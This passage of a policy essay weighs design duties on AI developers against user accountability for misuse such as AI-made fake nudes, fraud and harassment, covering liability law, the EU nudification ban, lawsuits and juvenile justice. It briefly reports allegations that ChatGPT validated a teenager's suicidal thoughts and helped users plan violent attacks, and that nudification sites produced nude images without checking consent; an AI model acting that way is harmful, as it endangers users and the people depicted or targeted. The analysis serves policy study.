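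The middle row is the most debatable. Adults have good reasons to edit photographs of other people, and it would be unreasonable to make them prove their self-control first. A pause would be a much smaller burden. The product could ask the user to confirm that the person in the picture has agreed, then wait half a minute before producing the result.

Some evidence suggests that small obstacles work. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates that adding inconvenience changes behaviour by 0.67 standard deviations, but this rests on only five results, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19. In the warning experiments, many people also turned back when a message interrupted them. None of this research tested a pause in an AI image tool.

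The pause would have to be rare. If a service handled a million image edits a day, a 30-second wait on each would add up to about 8,300 hours of users' time a day. Applying the pause only to the 2% of edits that substantially changed a real person's face or body would cut that to about 170 hours. People are also less likely to start clicking through the pause without reading if they rarely see it.

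Adults could also choose limits for themselves. In the present-bias example, the impulsive person refrained when he decided a week ahead, so an adult who sometimes regrets what he does at night might agree in advance to block certain functions after midnight. Removing the block would need to involve a delay, or he would switch it off in the moment. ChatGPT already lets adults name a Trusted Contact, whom OpenAI can notify about a serious risk of suicide, but that feature doesn't cover harm to others.

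Few people would sign up for such a block because they expected to hurt someone. The 30-year-old wouldn't, since she can't ordinarily imagine fabricating messages from her former partner. Only a limit on all adults could affect her, and even then the chatbot would have to recognise her request as misuse. A page of abusive messages in a man's name could also be dialogue for a novel or evidence that she is copying out for a lawyer. Asking what the messages are for would delay her by a few seconds, and she could lie. Once she has the text, she can send it from her own email account, where the chatbot's limits don't apply.

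## Design duties on developers and the responsibility left to users

A company can drop restrictions it set for itself, perhaps because it is losing users to a less careful rival. A design duty removes that choice by legally requiring the company to build its product in a way that reduces foreseeable harm, including harm from misuse. A company that fails to do so can face fines or damages.

### The least-cost avoider

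The economic argument for such duties comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that the law place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This party is now often called the least-cost avoider.

AI developers often seem to fit that description. They see millions of requests, so they learn what people try to do, and one product change affects every user at once. CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that the companies that design and profit from AI systems are best placed to anticipate harm.

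Suppose a photo-editing service has 20 million users, and a filter costing $2 million a year would prevent 4,000 fake nudes. The filter would cost $500 per image prevented, or 10 cents per user. If schools and police spent $3,000 on each investigation, and each one deterred one further image, preventing 4,000 images would cost $12 million. These figures are invented, but the filter's advantage is realistic because its cost barely rises with the number of people it stops.

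*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, argues that the law should place liability on the party best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and then to act on the comparison. A 15-year-old acting on impulse in front of his friends isn't making that comparison, so making him liable changes little at that moment, even though he could prevent the harm at no cost by putting the phone down.

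The same test has a different result for the 17-year-old. He weighs what he could gain against what he could lose, and a filter can hardly distinguish his fictitious seller's messages from a real seller's. Blocking them all would burden honest users. For planned fraud, the user may well be the least-cost avoider if he has a realistic chance of being caught.

### Foreseeable misuse

Product liability law determines when a maker must pay for harm its product causes. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Foreseeable risks include some that arise from misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people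 in crashes, because crashes are a predictable, though unintended, result of driving.

Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. Three young men died in 2017 when their car crashed at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents alleged that many users expected a reward for recording such a speed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court ruled that the federal law protecting websites from liability for users' posts did not block the parents' claim over the filter's design. The court did not decide whether Snap was to blame.

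Critics of design duties object that developers are not responsible for what users freely choose to do. Making a fake nude is a deliberate act, unlike skidding in a car, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. In 2005 Congress went further and shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal shootings, even though such shootings are foreseeable.

But in law, a crime does not excuse someone's carelessness if the risk of that crime is the reason they should have taken care. For example, a locksmith who leaves a client's front door open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar.

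That exception applies most strongly to nudification tools, which are made to undress people. It applies fairly strongly to general image editors, because after the Grok episode no company can claim that it didn't expect requests to undress people. It applies only weakly to a chatbot that drafts an ordinary sales message. In all these cases, the user remains responsible too. Two parties can both be fully to blame for the same harm, so a duty on the developer doesn't reduce what the student owes the classmate.

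Walczak (2026), in *From Age Gates to Accountability in AI Design*, goes further and suggests that when a design foreseeably does disproportionate harm to children, developers should have to show that no less harmful alternative was reasonably available. This is sensible when the developer has the evidence, as it usually does, but Walczak is concerned with harm to young users rather than harm they do to others.

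### Child-resistant packaging

Since the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the United States has used a design duty to protect people who can't weigh a danger. Young children were swallowing medicines and household chemicals. Warning labels were useless to them, and parents could not watch them all day, so the law required packaging that most small children can't open.

Makers have to show that the packaging works. In the standard test, up to 200 children aged about three and a half to just over four get five minutes to open a package. A tester then shows them how it opens, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. At least 85% must fail in the first period, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end. In a separate test, at least 90% of older adults must be able to open the package and close it properly.

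In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Rodgers estimated that the packaging had reduced deaths of children under five from these drugs by up to 45%, preventing about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. The estimate accounts for other changes, such as the general decline in accidental deaths.

Viscusi (1984) was more sceptical of safety caps. In *The Lulling Effect*, he found no clear benefit for aspirin beyond the existing downward trend, and a rise in poisonings from other painkillers. He suggested that the caps had made parents less careful, and that some people left bottles open because the caps were awkward. Rodgers had more years of data and looked at deaths rather than all poisonings, so his estimate is probably the better guide to the most serious harm. The lulling effect could still matter for AI, because a school that trusts a chatbot's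 teen mode may stop talking to students about fake nudes.

The packaging standard allows for some children opening the package, and it protects adults' access as well as children's safety. In a similar test for an image tool, 200 volunteers without technical training might spend ten minutes trying to digitally undress consenting adults in photographs. At least 95% of the volunteers would have to fail, and at least 90% of ordinary edits would have to go through. This standard would be much easier to enforce than a general promise of safety.

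As with driving, the comparison with child-resistant caps is limited because people blocked by one AI tool may switch to a less restrictive one, while a toddler who can't open a bottle won't go looking for one that opens more easily.

### Bans on nudification tools

The strictest design duty is a ban on the product itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

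As Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out, the ban covers a provider in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

In the second situation, the law covers foreseeable misuse. A general image tool can stay on the market, but its provider must plan for people who try to abuse it, including those who get round its safeguards without significant technical changes. The regulation's introductory text suggests measures such as removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

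The ban applies to "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, only when they use it for the purpose of making the material. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish article on the new rules, interprets this as covering private individuals. That reading looks doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The 15-year-old would probably answer to his school and to national criminal law instead.

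*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to tick a box or dismiss a warning to confirm that the person in the picture had consented. When the investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, none of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude result for free.

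A consent box relies on user accountability, since it leaves the whole decision to the person least likely to make it well. The regulation goes further by requiring tools intended for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

One day is too short to judge the EU's ban on AI "nudification". NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one site that had disappeared was governed by Estonian law, and that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. It also quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, who compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

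Her comparison points to a problem that Becker's model would predict. Fines deter companies only if companies expect to pay them. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A nudification business with sales of €5 million would therefore risk at most

7% × €5,000,000 = €350,000

If a company's owners put the chance of a €350,000 fine at 5%, the expected cost is €17,500. Companies have more time than a 15-year-old to weigh that risk, so the threat of a fine should work better on them, but detection and enforcement still have to be credible.

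The UK Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering the tools that generate these images. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws on fake intimate images and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or tools. Most target the individuals who create, request or share the images, so American states have relied mainly on user accountability.

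| Place | Who is responsible | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers, and deployers who set out to make the material | The tool's purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
| United Kingdom | People who make or supply nudification tools | Making or supplying the tool |
| Tennessee | Anyone who knowingly possesses, distributes or produces the tool | What the tool is designed to do |
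| Arkansas | Providers and developers of image generators | Actual use to make a fake, without reasonable safeguards |
| Minnesota | Whoever owns or controls a site, app or other service | Letting users nudify an image |

Ding and colleagues point out that an unused tool designed to digitally undress people could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Minnesota's law, passed in May 2026, covers the app but not the model behind it.

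### Makers who escape the duty

Design duties work best on companies with a name, an office and money to lose. Many nudification sites lack these, but they depend on companies that have them. An audit by the publication Indicator, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 such sites, and that 53 let people sign in with Google. In early 2026, another investigation found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage.

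In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose extending duties to app stores, payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register web addresses. They also want rules for "gateway" sites, which place links to nudification tools beside a named person's biography or portrait. Their audit found 22 members of the European Parliament on such sites. Putting the target and the tool on one page makes it easier for a user to act on impulse.

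Cutting off suppliers will not stop determined people. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. But a missing app or search result may be enough to stop a 15-year-old.

Design duties are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the nudification sites sent pictures to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Alexandersson, the EU ban may apply to someone who modifies a model and offers a finished undressing tool, but it is unclear whether the ban covers publishing the model's weights. Even if it does, the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

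A duty to block images on the device itself could reach further. In September 2026 the British government announced legislation to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on devices and platforms (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). The government's main concern is grooming and exploitation, but a phone that blocked every nude image would also block the output of nudification sites, whoever ran them and wherever they were. Child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning (Stanciuc, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, 2026). This objection is serious, because software that inspects every picture on a phone could later be used to look for other things.

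### Speech, useful products and large firms

Design duties can also make companies too cautious. If a company pays damages for a harmful image but gains little from any single harmless one, it is safer for the company to refuse doubtful requests. Suppose a service handles a million edits a day, of which 200 are attempts to undress someone in a photo. A filter that blocks 90% of those attempts and 1% of everything else would stop 180 harmful edits and about 10,000 harmless ones.

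The EU ban limits this problem by being narrow. It leaves out cartoonish pictures, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or explicit activity, images of people who can't be identified, and images made with consent. It also requires general tools to have only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A duty to prevent all harmful text would be much more dangerous to speech, because fiction, journalism and legal advice often need the same words as a threat or a scam.

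Design duties may also favor large firms. The $2 million filter in the earlier example costs a company with 20 million users 10 cents per user, but it would cost a rival with 100,000 users $20 per user. Shared or publicly funded filters would narrow the gap. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake for nudification tools, since most of their makers are small. The EU already has a milder form of this problem because it sets lower fines for small firms.

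### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most American lawsuits and laws on chatbots concern harm to the user. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

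In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about self-harm. OpenAI replied in November that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and it pointed to terms that forbid users to bypass its safeguards. This is a weak use of user accountability, because a company can't reasonably count its terms as a safeguard if it can foresee that teenagers in crisis will ignore them.

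The argument is even weaker when the victim is someone else, such as a classmate shown in a generated picture. That person never agreed to the terms under which the user may have accepted sole responsibility when he opened his account.

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but share lawyers, that their complaints contain long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble claims Meta had recently settled. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the sum won from Meta at $942 million.

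These complaints allege that ChatGPT harmed users by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, and that it endangered others by helping people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. Consumer protection law is an indirect way to impose a design duty, because much of it concerns whether a company misled the public. A company could partly comply by making more modest safety claims without changing the product.

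| Law or case | Main harm at issue | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | Suicide, self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person | The user |
| *Garcia* and *Raine* | Suicide | The user |
| The eight states' suits | Suicide, delusions, bad medical advice, help with violence | Mostly the user, sometimes other people |
| British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge | Failure to warn the police about a user | Other people |
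| EU nudification ban | Fake intimate images | Other people |

California's law, signed in October 2025, requires companion services to remind people that they are talking to an AI and to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. A company could comply fully and still do nothing about a user who plans to hurt someone else.

A developer's duty to protect a young user can conflict with its duty to protect other people from him. A distressed teenager needs a chatbot that keeps talking and doesn't alarm him, and privacy may make him more willing to ask for help. Preventing violence may require the company to stop the conversation and tell the police. Stronger protection for young users therefore won't automatically protect their classmates.

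### What OpenAI and child-safety groups propose

OpenAI accepts that regulation should require some safeguards. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for age prediction, a more protective version when a user's age is uncertain, published child-safety policies, and parental controls. Its minimum policy for under-18s would bar chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm, producing graphic or immersive sexual or violent content, helping with dangerous stunts or illegal substances, reinforcing harmful body ideals, or encouraging users to keep secrets from trusted adults.

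All five protect the teenager. The list doesn't mention fake nudes, fraud or harassment, although OpenAI's ordinary rules forbid all three for users of all ages.

Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026) argues that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility". It calls on companies to take more responsibility by making products safe for minors before release, instead of responding after a child has been harmed. Fazlullah and colleagues still value teaching children to use technology responsibly, but don't expect it to be enough.

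OpenAI and Common Sense Media both support age assurance and protective defaults, but they differ mainly on how much discretion companies should keep. OpenAI warns against prescriptive rules that treat all services alike, and wants the law to distinguish AI tools from social media. For Common Sense Media, Fazlullah and colleagues argue that companies have used such discretion to protect profits, citing documents from lawsuits against social media firms. Their case is stronger where only the company holds the evidence, but OpenAI has a fair point that rules written for addictive feeds may not suit a homework tool.

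Neither proposal gives much attention to misuse by young users. The opening chapters of the Common Sense Media paper present fake images mainly as a danger to children whose pictures companies collect, rather than as something children make of each other.

Any design duty should require evidence that the safeguard works. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* found that researchers had only proposed safeguards for most of the risks in 100 studies of young people and AI, and that they had built few safeguards and evaluated even fewer. Existing evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether the safeguards protected young people from harm.

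### What accountability still does

When the maker of a tool is out of reach, as with a model running at home or many foreign nudification sites, the user may be the only person anyone can hold responsible. Accountability may do little to deter misuse in these cases, but it can still stop someone who has already started.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* mentions a 2025 Spanish police investigation of a 17-year-old accused of using AI to make and sell fake nudes of 16 classmates. If the accusation is true, stopping him after the first victim would have spared the other 15, even if the penalty deterred no one else. Adults would have had to find the images, remove his access to the tools and monitor him for a while, since a ban from one service would not have been enough.

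Accountability is also the main way to give victims redress. A filter can't delete pictures that are already in a group chat, find out who has copies, or pay for counselling. A school can move the offender so that the victim doesn't have to change classes. Companies should contribute to any damages where their design made the harm easier, because a 15-year-old can rarely pay them.

Finally, holding people responsible signals to everyone that the act is wrong. In the earlier surveys, many young people who knew that fake nudes do harm could still excuse them as jokes. A school that consistently treats such images as abuse makes that excuse harder to use. This works slowly, by changing what students think is normal, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a penalty in a heated moment. No study described here has measured its effect on AI misuse.

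### Why the young are less blameworthy

*Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* (Steinberg and Scott, 2003) argues that adolescents deserve less punishment than adults for the same crime because their judgement is less mature, they are more vulnerable to pressure from others, and their characters are still forming, so a bad act is weaker evidence of a bad person. The paper treats a typical 15-year-old as responsible, but less so than an adult, unlike a young child or a person with severe mental illness, who may not be responsible at all.

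The US Supreme Court relied on this work in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The justices held, by five votes to four, that immaturity, susceptibility to peers and unformed character make juveniles less culpable, and added that the same traits probably make them harder to deter. Because blame and deterrence therefore tend to weaken together, it is harder to justify using harsher sentences to make up for poor deterrence.

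The facts of the case fit that reasoning badly. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he planned a murder, and he had told friends that they could get away with it because they were minors, so he had considered the punishment and discounted it. The Court still chose a fixed age because it doubted that juries could reliably identify the rare adolescent who deserved the death penalty.

The 15-year-old has the strongest claim to reduced blame for misusing AI, since all three reasons apply to him. Immature judgement and peer pressure explain little of the 17-year-old's fraud, but his character may still change. The 30-year-old has no claim based on age, although she may have acted with as little thought as the 15-year-old. Courts can consider her state of mind when sentencing, but the law expects adults to control their anger.

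### Responses short of prosecution

Reduced blame justifies a milder response, but not ignoring what happened. Schools and courts have options between a warning and a conviction. They can require the offender to delete the images, apologise, attend classes on consent, give up access to certain devices, or help repair the harm. Diversion means sending an offender to a programme with such requirements, or releasing them with a warning, instead of taking the case through court.

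*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviewed 29 controlled trials involving 7,304 young people. Going through the juvenile court did not reduce later offending. On most measures, young people who went through it did slightly worse, especially compared with those diverted to a programme that offered services. Unlike the raw Pathways figures, these trials compared similar offenders, although many of them are old and most involved less serious offences.

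Restorative programmes bring an offender together with the victim, or someone representing the victim, to discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it. The evidence that they reduce reoffending is mixed:

| Study | What it covered | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013), *Restorative Justice Conferencing* | Ten randomised trials, including adults | Modest fall over two years |
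| Livingstone, Macdonald and Carr (2013), *Restorative justice conferencing for reducing recidivism in young offenders* | Four trials, 1,447 young offenders | No clear difference |
| Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* | One trial in San Francisco, 143 teenagers facing felony charges | 44% fewer rearrested within six months |

The San Francisco result is encouraging because the offences were fairly serious and the difference lasted for years. But the group that faced ordinary prosecution had only 44 teenagers, so the true effect could be much smaller. The programme also combined the meeting with months of supervision and the threat that the prosecutor could revive the charges if a teenager did not keep the agreement.

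Schools have had less success changing behaviour with restorative methods. *Can Restorative Practices Improve School Climate and Curb Suspensions?* (Augustine, Engberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial in 44 Pittsburgh schools. Students in the restorative schools lost fewer days to suspension, but arrests did not fall, and academic results for the middle grades got worse. Fewer suspensions are worthwhile in themselves, but they don't show that students treated each other better.

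None of these trials involved fake nudes. A meeting could help a victim who wants to explain how the image affected her, and Strang and colleagues found that victims who took part in conferences were generally more satisfied than those whose cases went through the ordinary process. But a meeting could also harm a girl who feels pressure to forgive a boy she sees every day. A school should therefore let her refuse without losing any protection, and should remove the images before anyone discusses a meeting.

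Diversion suits a first offence by the 15-year-old better than a fraud that took weeks to plan. It would also be a poor response to someone who continues making images after a first intervention, or who uses them to extort money. Prosecutors need to keep those cases, partly because an offender has little reason to complete a milder programme if he knows that leaving it has no consequences.
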